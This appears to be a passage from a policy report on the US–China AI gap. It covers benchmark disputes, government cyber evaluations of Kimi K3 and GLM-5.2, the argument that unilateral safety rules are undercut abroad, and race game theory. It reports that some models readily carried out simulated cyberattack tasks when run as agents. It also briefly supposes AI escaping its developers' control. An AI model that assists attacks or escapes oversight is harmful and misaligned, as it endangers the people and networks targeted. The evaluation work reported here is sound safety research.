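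CAISI found a similar discrepancy in July for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would have put it at most two months behind Anthropic. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability on par with GPT-5.2's, which dates from December 2025. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than either model Z.ai named.

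The difference comes mainly from which tests a developer reports. It does not show that the companies invented their results, since CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond on both models and reproduced the developers' figures. Moonshot published results from 35 tests for Kimi K3, 24 of which measured agent tasks or the handling of images. As scaling01 pointed out, the 35 included no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Moonshot left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Epoch AI's early results put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old.

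American developers also tune their models to public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about the successor to GLM-5.2, describes this as standard in the industry, with many companies buying training data for whichever tests they are behind on. It suggests that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public tests than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its ranking directly affects its share price. If so, public tests will make Chinese models look slightly better than they are. Opus 4.6 is also much further behind GPT-5.5 on the two held-out tests than on the software-repair test, and that alone doesn't show that Anthropic cheated. Some of the difference is probably because PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 separate newer models from older ones especially well.

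### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI is part of the US government, which has said it wants to win an AI race against China, so its findings on Chinese models need checking. Any bias could run in either direction, because finding a wide gap would help American companies sell their models abroad, while finding a narrow one would strengthen the case for tighter export controls.

CAISI did take some precautions, such as choosing its tests before it saw the results. When a prompt that Z.ai recommended raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent, CAISI used it. It also published findings unfavourable to American companies, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. The best reason to trust its main result is that Epoch, which is not a government body, reached nearly the same one. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.2 points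 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 has 150. The check is not fully independent, because both organisations use GPQA-Diamond.

CAISI's statistical method is more open to criticism than its motive. Its formula gives each model a single ability score and assumes that every task distinguishes strong models from weak ones equally well, whereas Epoch estimates how well each test does this. A single score describes DeepSeek V4 Pro poorly, because the model matches GPT-5.5 in school mathematics but solves fewer than half as many cybersecurity challenges. The result therefore depends on how much each subject counts, and CAISI gives equal weight to five: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In the April evaluation, it listed only one test each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, and DeepSeek did badly on both. CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score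 from part of that test. The gap would have been smaller if mathematics and science had counted for more.

Expressing a gap in ability as a number of months adds further uncertainty. CAISI's July assessment lists results for GLM-5.2 beside those for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two models are within about two percentage points of each other on all seven tests of mathematics, science and software, and GLM-5.2 is clearly ahead only in cybersecurity, with 39 per cent against 32. But CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December, which put two models with very similar results on most tests four months apart. CAISI had also changed its set of tests between the two assessments, and the July results include no test of abstract reasoning. The apparent fall in China's lag from eight months in April to six in June may therefore owe as much to CAISI's choices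 as to Z.ai's work on GLM-5.2.

### Percentages from votes and leaderboards

The very small gaps come from rankings that nobody has converted into months. Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 per cent for March 2026 comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The leading American model was about 39 points ahead of the leading Chinese one, with both rated around 1,500.

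A 39-point lead gives the American model odds of 1.25 to one of winning a vote (ten to the power of 39/400), so it wins about 56 per cent of the votes between the two. Equal models would win 50 per cent each. The lead is modest, but 2.7 per cent is not a useful measure of it.

The percentage gap between two Arena ratings is arbitrary, because only the difference in points has meaning. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every model's rating, the American model would still win 56 per cent of the votes, but the gap would be more than 8 per cent. The same is true of CAISI's and Epoch's scales. When Kimi K3 came out, its Epoch score was only about 3 per cent below the best American one, but that gap corresponds to four or five months.

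Arena also doesn't directly measure how well models solve difficult problems, because most people ask questions that any leading model can answer well and then choose between the answers partly on style. Within hours of its launch, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. scaling01 mentions the same success on an Arena ranking for making attractive web pages. That result matters to a business that wants such pages, but it is weak evidence about whether Kimi K3 could do a week of research or find flaws in a bank's software.

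The October figure comes from LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analysis by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, its best score was 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The gap was just under 3 per cent, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year.

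LiveBench scores run from zero to 100, so a percentage difference means more than it does on Arena, but it still depends on how one counts. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so one could equally say that the Chinese model's shortfall was 14 per cent larger. The 3 per cent figure also compares only the best model from each country. DeepSeek's ranked sixth overall, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Lea warned that such rankings shift. He was writing about whether Chinese companies can win customers, and for that "comparable performance" at a lower price may be all that matters.

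Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes the index on which Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. By scaling01's count, 58 per cent of the index depends on agent tasks and short coding problems, which are close to what customers pay for. scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 ranked third on it in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models in the meantime, and since a single company can occupy several places, the fall may reflect only a few weeks of American releases.

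### Cybersecurity

For safety policy, the gap in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ones, and governments have tested it most openly in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result in 41 tries, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

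Because Britain also signed this assessment, it is harder to dismiss as American advocacy, although Britain is hardly neutral either. The agencies call the results preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on a single set of tasks, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Readers also cannot convert 17 steps out of 32 into a lag in months, because the later steps may be much harder than the earlier ones.

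Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3 is far behind on average, but a defender also has to worry about an attacker's best attempt out of many. GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, reached only step 11 on average, so the best open-weight result had improved quickly.

Agencies have estimated somewhat shorter lags for cyber abilities than the eight months CAISI estimated for DeepSeek. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old at the time. AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's estimate covered only cyber tasks, though NDTV reported it as a finding about Chinese AI in general.

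Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported in August that Zhipu claimed its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 differed considerably from Zhipu's own account of that model, so it would be premature to conclude from this single test that the gap in cybersecurity has closed before someone else repeats it.

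These tests compare what the models can do with few restrictions. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that the models would not refuse to take part, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when CAISI set it to develop attacks as an agent. An ordinary user with bad intentions may therefore get the most help from a Chinese model, even though American models are more capable.

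### The gap in late 2026

By the autumn, reports disagreed even about whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Seven weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence announced that it had reached a record low, Ahmed (2026) argued in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, on the technology site Tom's Hardware, that it was widening. He reported scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for the United States and 47 for China, which is 28 per cent lower. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since July, when Kimi K3 was third, so the scores from the two dates are not comparable. The new method may include harder tests, which would spread the scores out even if no American developer had moved further ahead.

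Ahmed also cited Epoch AI's latest estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is longer than the four to five months estimated for Kimi K3 in July, and it is the best evidence for a widening gap, since Epoch's index is meant to stay comparable when tests are added or dropped. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K3 alone runs from under three months to seven. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so release timing may explain some of the difference. Six to seven months is also almost exactly the average gap since 2023. The nine months in Ahmed's headline is his own projection, and nobody had measured a gap that long.

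The 2026 figures fit a lag that fluctuated around half a year at least as well as they fit a lasting change in either direction. The fall from 15 per cent to 3 per cent on LiveBench looks more dramatic, but it comes from a single leaderboard on which the best models have similar scores.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds it odd that many people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or even winning while evaluations kept showing Chinese models months behind. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, attributes this partly to people confusing models' capabilities with other things, such as China's electricity supply or the popularity of its open-weight models. The leaderboards probably contribute too, because someone who follows the news will hear when a Chinese model ranks first but is much less likely to hear when it drops to ninth.

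### Where the methods agree

No Chinese model ranked first on a broad measure of ability in 2026. American models led Epoch's index, CAISI's tests, LiveBench, Artificial Analysis and, in March, Arena's general ranking. Chinese models ranked first only in narrower fields, such as coding on Arena, or in results that developers published about their own models.

Using broad tests, analysts estimated that the best Chinese models of 2026 were roughly four to eight months behind American ones. The usefulness index from Artificial Analysis showed a shorter gap. The lag was usually longer on unfamiliar tasks with many steps than on public tests of knowledge and mathematics. The methods are too imprecise to distinguish a five-month gap from a seven-month gap in a given month, so a policy that depends on that difference lacks good evidence.

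The lag is also short by any of these measures. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored higher in July 2026 than every American model released by the end of 2025, though its lead over GPT-5.2 Pro is within the margin of error. An American developer that released a model with a dangerous general ability at the end of 2025 could therefore expect an open-weight Chinese model to have a similar ability by the following summer. Cyberattacks may be an exception, because Kimi K3 was weaker at them than its overall score suggests.

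## The argument that one country's safety measures are undercut elsewhere

A six-month lag is short enough to worry people on both sides of the debate about safety rules. An American senator can fear that a delay of a few months would give China the lead, while a British minister can fear that a company in California or Beijing will release whatever Britain forbids. Both fears are versions of the undercutting argument, but they rest on different claims, and evidence against one may not apply to the other.

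### Three versions

In the relocation version of the argument, developers respond to a safety measure by moving their work abroad or by keeping their products out of the country. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems, calls choosing not to develop in places with stricter rules "regulatory flight". Developers can move away only from countries that host them, but they can withhold products from any country with customers, so Segal's warning that companies might cut off weaker states applies almost everywhere.

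In the overtaking version of the argument, a rival takes the lead while the regulated country slows down. This can worry only a country that has the lead or is close enough to hope for it, which at present means the United States and China. An article on Lawfare, a website about national security law, quotes a technology lobbyist who supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws because state-by-state rules "will only slow us down" in a race with China. A French minister may also worry that rules will leave France further behind, but that is a worry about prosperity, since France has no lead at the frontier to lose.

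The irrelevance version of the argument applies to countries with no frontier developer and holds that dangerous models will be built abroad whatever those countries do. If Kenya banned the training of frontier models, for example, no company would have to change its plans. The ban would be useless rather than harmful. This version is therefore hard to combine with the claim that safety measures let foreign rivals overtake a country's developers, since a law that has no effect on frontier development can't make anyone lose a lead.

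### The premises

The overtaking version needs the most assumptions:

- The measure slows development at home.
- Developers elsewhere do not slow down as well.
- What they build is at least as dangerous as what the regulated developers would have built.
- The resulting harm crosses borders.
- The country loses more from all this than it gains in safety.

The irrelevance version can hold without the slowdown, but only if foreign developers carry on and the harm crosses borders. The relocation version holds only if the measure is so burdensome that leaving is cheaper than complying.

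Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, makes the fullest attack on the overtaking version in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and regulate later. He finds versions of this view in Beijing as well as Washington. China's final rules for generative AI, from July 2023, dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

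Abiri accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He identifies three premises behind the claim that it would. The "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of unregulated speed produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase. The confusingly named "low drag" assumption is that safety rules slow developers enough that removing them brings a real gain in speed. The "net security benefit" assumption is that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of getting there without safeguards. He considers all three false, though his evidence is better on some than on others.

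### What safety rules cost developers

The most quoted figures on cost concern the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that places its heaviest duties on uses of AI it classes as high-risk. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 per system and adds up to 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17 per cent figure to an estimate from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. That estimate does not cover the Act's duties on frontier developers, which lawmakers added later.

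A percentage estimated for ordinary systems is also a poor guide to very large ones, because compliance costs such as legal staff do not grow in proportion to training costs. For this reason, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would be a small fraction of what frontier developers spend.

The blogger Scott Alexander compared the cost of safety testing with the cost of training a model in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered the American laws and bills most discussed in 2025, such as California's SB 53, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He put the budgets of two non-profit organisations that do such testing at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which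 is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he gave for training OpenAI's next large model.

People at AI companies told Alexander that the real burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested it would equal 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for possible later demands, such as outside audits, making 2 per cent in total. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards. Epoch AI's newer estimates imply a computing advantage closer to sevenfold, which the same 2 per cent would reduce to about 6.9. Even a 17 per cent overhead would leave it at six. The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before direct costs threatened the American lead.

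*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that direct costs are the wrong measure. Facebook has about 2,000 legal staff among 80,000 employees, and the reply argues that they slow the business by much more than their 2.5 per cent share. Rules might also put off the young researchers whom AI companies most want to hire. These effects are plausible, but the reply doesn't measure them. Facebook's lawyers deal with much more than safety, and nobody knows how fast the company would move without them.

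Abiri goes further than Alexander and argues that good rules can speed companies up. His evidence comes mostly from other industries. The British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which firms test new products under supervision, cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and participating firms raised 15 per cent more funding. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced fees to pay for reviews and later reformed the process.

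These cases show that a rule's design can greatly change its cost, but not that firms would be slower with no rule at all, because a sandbox is an easier way through existing regulations and the drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one. Abiri also offers a survey of institutional investors as early evidence on AI regulation, but it was about digital assets. He acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, citing research that estimates the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform passed after the 2008 crisis, at over $50 billion a year.

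When competitors are only months apart, delay matters more than money. Abiri notes that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. He rightly cites this as evidence that China is no "wild west", but the delay was nearly as long as the average American lead. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. The same type of rule can therefore use up most of a developer's lead or almost none of it, depending on how quickly officials work.

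### Whether developers leave

Threats to leave are easier to document than departures. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. OpenAI stayed after the Act became law. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Considering a move does not commit a founder to making one, and the survey's sponsor emphasised shortages of capital and talent. When Anthropic warned the White House in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, it gave energy supply as the reason.

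The legal scholar Anu Bradford, on whom Abiri relies, likewise attributes most of Europe's technology gap to causes other than digital regulation, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy. She accepts that compliance is costly, especially for small firms. A strict enough safety law might still drive developers away, but anyone predicting this is relying on warnings from companies with an interest in lighter rules.

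A developer can also move its computing abroad without moving its offices. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that companies may shift to data centres in countries with lower standards, and proposes that countries harmonise their rules in response. Something similar could happen within a single market. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects some developers to choose whichever member state's sandbox looks least strict.

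The threat of relocation is weakest in the United States, because a developer that left would move away from most of the world's AI chips and investment. It is stronger in a country like Britain, where the main frontier laboratory belongs to a foreign company that could expand its teams in California instead. Even then, the loss would be limited. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, suggests that users, rather than developers, may capture most of the economic value of frontier AI. If so, a country should worry less about losing a headquarters than about losing access to the models.

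A company can also withhold a product more easily than it can move, since it can block users in one country without closing an office or losing staff. The firms that Vance mentioned in Paris did this to avoid the costs of European data protection law. A large market has some protection because the company gives up the revenue from every customer it blocks, but a small country that acts alone has much less.

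Economists have long studied a similar fear, the "pollution haven" hypothesis, which holds that polluting industries move to countries with weak environmental rules. In a 2017 review that Abiri cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Abiri also cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies, which he says found that environmental rules consistently promote innovation. In a footnote, he describes the finding more cautiously, saying that strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity.

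This research is a reason to doubt predictions of mass departure, but the comparison has limits. A steelworks takes years to build and cannot move, while a company can send a training job to another country in a day if it has chips there. An average across thousands of factories is also a weak guide to an industry with a handful of leading firms, where one departure would matter much more. On the other hand, environmental rules usually apply where goods are made, so a company that moves production escapes them, whereas many AI rules apply where the product is sold, so a developer can avoid them only by giving up the customers there.

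### Whether others carry on

China already regulates its developers, and its authorities had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. The undercutting argument can still hold, because it requires only that an American slowdown would not lead Chinese developers to slow down too. Chinese rules are also a weak substitute for American caution about dangerous abilities, since much of their purpose is to control political content.

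An American slowdown might still slow China somewhat, because followers learn from leaders by distilling their models, reading their published research and hiring experienced staff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind. In the paper's main example, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's work. Gan derived that share from other assumptions, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it. The follower also continues its own research, and overtakes a leader that stops for long enough.

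Alexander suggests that American caution might strengthen advocates of caution in China, and that China is aiming to apply AI widely rather than to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The Strange Loop Canon reply calls this a convenient assumption, pointing out that DeepSeek's chief executive has said he believes in superintelligence and that the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly. An American policy that works only while Beijing is uninterested in superintelligence could fail within a year or two.

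In government tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 readily took on cyberattack tasks, which is good support for the premise that foreign models would be as dangerous, at least on safeguards. The main objection is that Chinese models are less capable. Until it improves, a weaker model with poor safeguards may do less damage than a more capable one whose safeguards fail.

Only some AI harms cross borders. A cyberattack or an engineered virus can reach any country, and so could an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. But if a hospital relies on a model that misreads scans, or an employer uses one that rejects qualified applicants, the victims are usually in the country where the model was used, and that country's courts and regulators can act. The undercutting argument therefore has little bearing on much of what AI laws cover, and its strength against one part of a law should not count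 against the whole law.

### Whether the loss outweighs the safety

People who fear being overtaken usually believe that coming first matters a great deal. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. If so, almost no safety measure would justify coming second. Coming first matters much less with ordinary technologies. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, another post on Alexander's blog, gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison perhaps won that race, and he grew rich, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has electricity.

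Losing the lead in AI would be a commercial setback if the technology is like electricity, but a technology that could give one country control of the world could also cause a catastrophe if something goes wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival might win the race to build it anyway, that the race might provoke a war, and that humanity might lose control of the technology. The power that would make the lead so valuable also makes haste more dangerous, so the size of the stakes alone does not determine whether a country should slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a related result in a formal model, where a high enough risk of catastrophe makes it rational to pause even if the rival keeps racing.

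The strongest argument against restraint is that it protects nobody if a less careful country builds the same system a few months later. The risk of losing control would then be the same or worse, with a different government in charge. The strength of this argument depends on what the leading country could do with those months.

Abiri argues against a durable American lead because past leads have been short. He cites Stanford HAI's figures for the Arena leaderboard, where the American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But percentages of Arena ratings mean very little, and Epoch's estimates in months show no comparable fall. Abiri is right that American developers have not turned their spending into a lead of several years, though they have kept renewing a short one.

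A short lead also supports Abiri's conclusion less well than he suggests. He argues that a country should not give up safety for an advantage that disappears within months. Such a lead is less valuable, but it is also easier to lose. A rule that delayed development by three months would hardly matter to a country five years ahead, but it would halve the lead of a country six months ahead. Abiri's argument therefore requires safety rules that cause little delay as well as little expense, and his evidence that such rules are possible comes mostly from finance and medicine.

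On the security benefit, Abiri groups the dangers by when they might arrive. AI-made disinformation and cyberattacks are already here. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the American stock market. Biological weapons, which AI may put within reach of more people, come next, followed by AI systems that humans cannot control. Abiri argues that deregulation removes the means of dealing with each. This is convincing for disinformation, because the remedies he describes, such as labels recording where an image came from, apply mainly to domestic platforms. It is less convincing for biological weapons if an attacker can get the same help from a foreign open-weight model.

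Many of those who warn about China have a commercial interest in light regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Alexander notes that some opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have favoured selling advanced chips to China. He cites an estimate that these sales could cut America's computing advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, a far larger effect than the 2 per cent he estimates for safety rules. Some people therefore use the argument selectively, though it could still be correct.

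### A duty to publish safety plans

The strength of this argument depends mainly on the safety measure. It is weak against a duty to publish safety plans, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the bill's main requirements are that developers publish their frameworks for managing risk, send the government confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties requires a company to stop or postpone anything, and complying would cost very little compared with training. Companies would therefore have little reason to leave the country, and there would be no slowdown for China to exploit.

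Publication could help rivals directly. Fist and colleagues think this risk is manageable even for general technical measurements of AI progress, which go well beyond safety plans, because most frontier companies in both countries probably understand them already. Fist and colleagues would still keep some details of new breakthroughs secret.

The remaining worry is that small rules lead to large ones. The Strange Loop Canon reply argues that regulation tends to expand once it has an apparatus behind it, as in finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks. Alexander draws the opposite lesson from aviation, which is that governments overreact after a disaster, so a modest rule that prevents one may also prevent a much stricter law. Either could be right, but an objection to some future law is a weak reason to reject one that imposes little burden now.

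### Mandatory testing before release

The argument has some force against mandatory testing, almost entirely because testing can cause delay. A two-week review would use up about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead, while one as long as the Chinese authorities' review of ERNIE Bot would use up most of it. A review lasting 9.9 months, the median for the improved American drug reviews that Abiri praises, would take longer than the lead itself. A government that wants to test models without risking its position needs a fixed deadline and enough skilled staff to meet it.

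A developer can continue its research while a model's release is delayed. As officials test the model, the developer can use it internally and start training the next one. It loses revenue and customer feedback, which matter, but it has less reason to fear being overtaken. Testing before release also does nothing about accidents that happen earlier, inside the company.

A country with no frontier developer can require tests before a model goes on sale there. It risks getting new models late or not at all, and the tests will not stop a criminal abroad from attacking it with a model that is not sold there. But calling the tests irrelevant is an overstatement, because they still protect the people who use approved models.

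### A halt to training above a threshold

The argument is strongest against one country acting alone to halt training above some threshold of computing power. A halt is meant to slow development, so there is no need to estimate hidden compliance costs to show that it would. Developers would have a strong reason to train elsewhere. If they could not, rivals abroad would continue, and a lead of about half a year would not protect the country for long. A country without frontier developers would not stop any current frontier training, but would prevent itself from developing frontier models in future.

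Gan's model illustrates the danger for a leading country, though it assumes very high risks. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. Two domestic rules that slow the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, raise that chance to 97 and 87 per cent because they let a less careful follower catch up. A rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, without slowing the leader, lowers it to 57 per cent. But this assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of ability. If the follower's programme remains dangerous after that, the chance is 99 per cent with or without the safety rule.

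The argument is compatible with some pauses. In the same model, a pause reduces the risk if the leader spends it on safety research and resumes development in time. Most people who want a pause also want other countries to join it. Alexander quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that includes China. If foreign developers stopped, the main premise of the undercutting argument would be false.

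### Rules on domestic use

A country can also regulate how people and businesses within its borders use AI. It can require a hospital to check a diagnostic model before relying on it, or make a bank liable when a model refuses a loan. The irrelevance version of the argument barely applies to these rules, because they work the same way whether the model came from California, Hangzhou or a free download, and a hospital cannot avoid them by moving its patients abroad. A country can also protect itself at the points where an attacker would use a model's help to cause physical harm. If laboratories that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous sequences, they can catch an attacker no matter which model helped design the sequences.

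Rules about how AI is used can be more expensive than rules for frontier developers, because they apply to many more organisations. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as Alexander describes it, institutions that use AI to make decisions about people must assess the effects every year, notify those affected and hear appeals. These requirements apply to schools and small businesses as well as large companies. He thinks such laws could help China more than frontier safety rules would, because China hopes to gain an advantage by using AI widely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that relying too much on rules about use would burden firms throughout the economy.

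The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also argues that widespread use will decide the competition, but it adds that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. On that view, a rule that prevents bad diagnoses may speed up adoption. Rules on use could plausibly slow adoption or speed it up, and the balance probably differs between a hospital and a small shop. Whatever their effect on adoption, these rules depend on people obeying the law. They offer little protection against a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home, and none against an accident in a foreign laboratory before anyone outside it has used the model.

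## Race dynamics between developers and between states

The undercutting argument depends on the assumption that foreign developers will carry on when domestic ones slow down, but it includes no reason why they would. The reason matters because a government that hurries only for fear of being left behind may accept an offer of mutual restraint that a government that wants to win will refuse. In a race dynamic, each competitor gives up safety for speed because it expects the others to do so.

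Trying to build AI faster than a rival is, by itself, ordinary competition. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60 hours a week because he thought this necessary to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. Longer hours would amount to a race dynamic only if Google also dropped safety tests because it expected OpenAI to drop them.

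States in an arms race mainly fear each other's weapons, but a country in an AI race also has reason to fear its own systems, which may do damage at home if they escape their developers' control. The two kinds of race overlap if governments want AI for military use. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead.

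### A two-country example

Suppose two countries each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with Country A's payoff first. The numbers are invented.

| | Country B is careful | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B is careful, country A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each although they could have had 3 each by being careful. A promise to be careful would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

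If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, mutual care becomes stable, because a country that expects the other to be careful gets 3 by being careful and 2 by racing. Mutual racing is also stable, because a careful country still gets 0 against a racer. Which outcome occurs depends on trust. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *q*, being careful is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so care is better when *q* is more than one half.

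Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a country that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back. The two countries need less trust when mutual restraint is worth more relative to racing.

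### When racing pays

Abraham and colleagues derive the payoffs from assumptions about AI. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control. When only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Racing is the best choice whatever the other country does if

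(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the racer's extra chance of coming first, *x*, multiplied by the advantage of being first. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is a quarter. Accelerating against a slower rival then raises a country's chance of winning from a half to three-quarters, a gain worth 2 (a quarter of the 8-point advantage). If the harm from the added danger is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is 3, mutual caution is stable.

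For AI, which case holds therefore depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, how much speed a country gains by cutting safety, and how dangerous the haste is. Alexander estimates that frontier safety rules cost about 2 per cent of what training costs. If he is roughly right, a country would have little reason to drop such modest measures, because doing so would hardly improve its chance of winning. It could gain more speed by skipping long delays for testing.

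*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. In its model, both sides get zero if nobody builds it, and a lone builder either wins or causes a catastrophe. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe means a loss of *D*, mutual restraint is stable when the probability of catastrophe is above *W* / (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

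How bad it would be to lose does not affect that threshold, because nobody loses if nobody builds. It matters in the RAND formula, which assumes that someone is certain to build AGI. In the post's model, fear of losing still raises the trust each side needs before it will hold back. A reader also objected that a leader might personally value winning very highly, because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The leader's payoffs may then differ a good deal from the country's.

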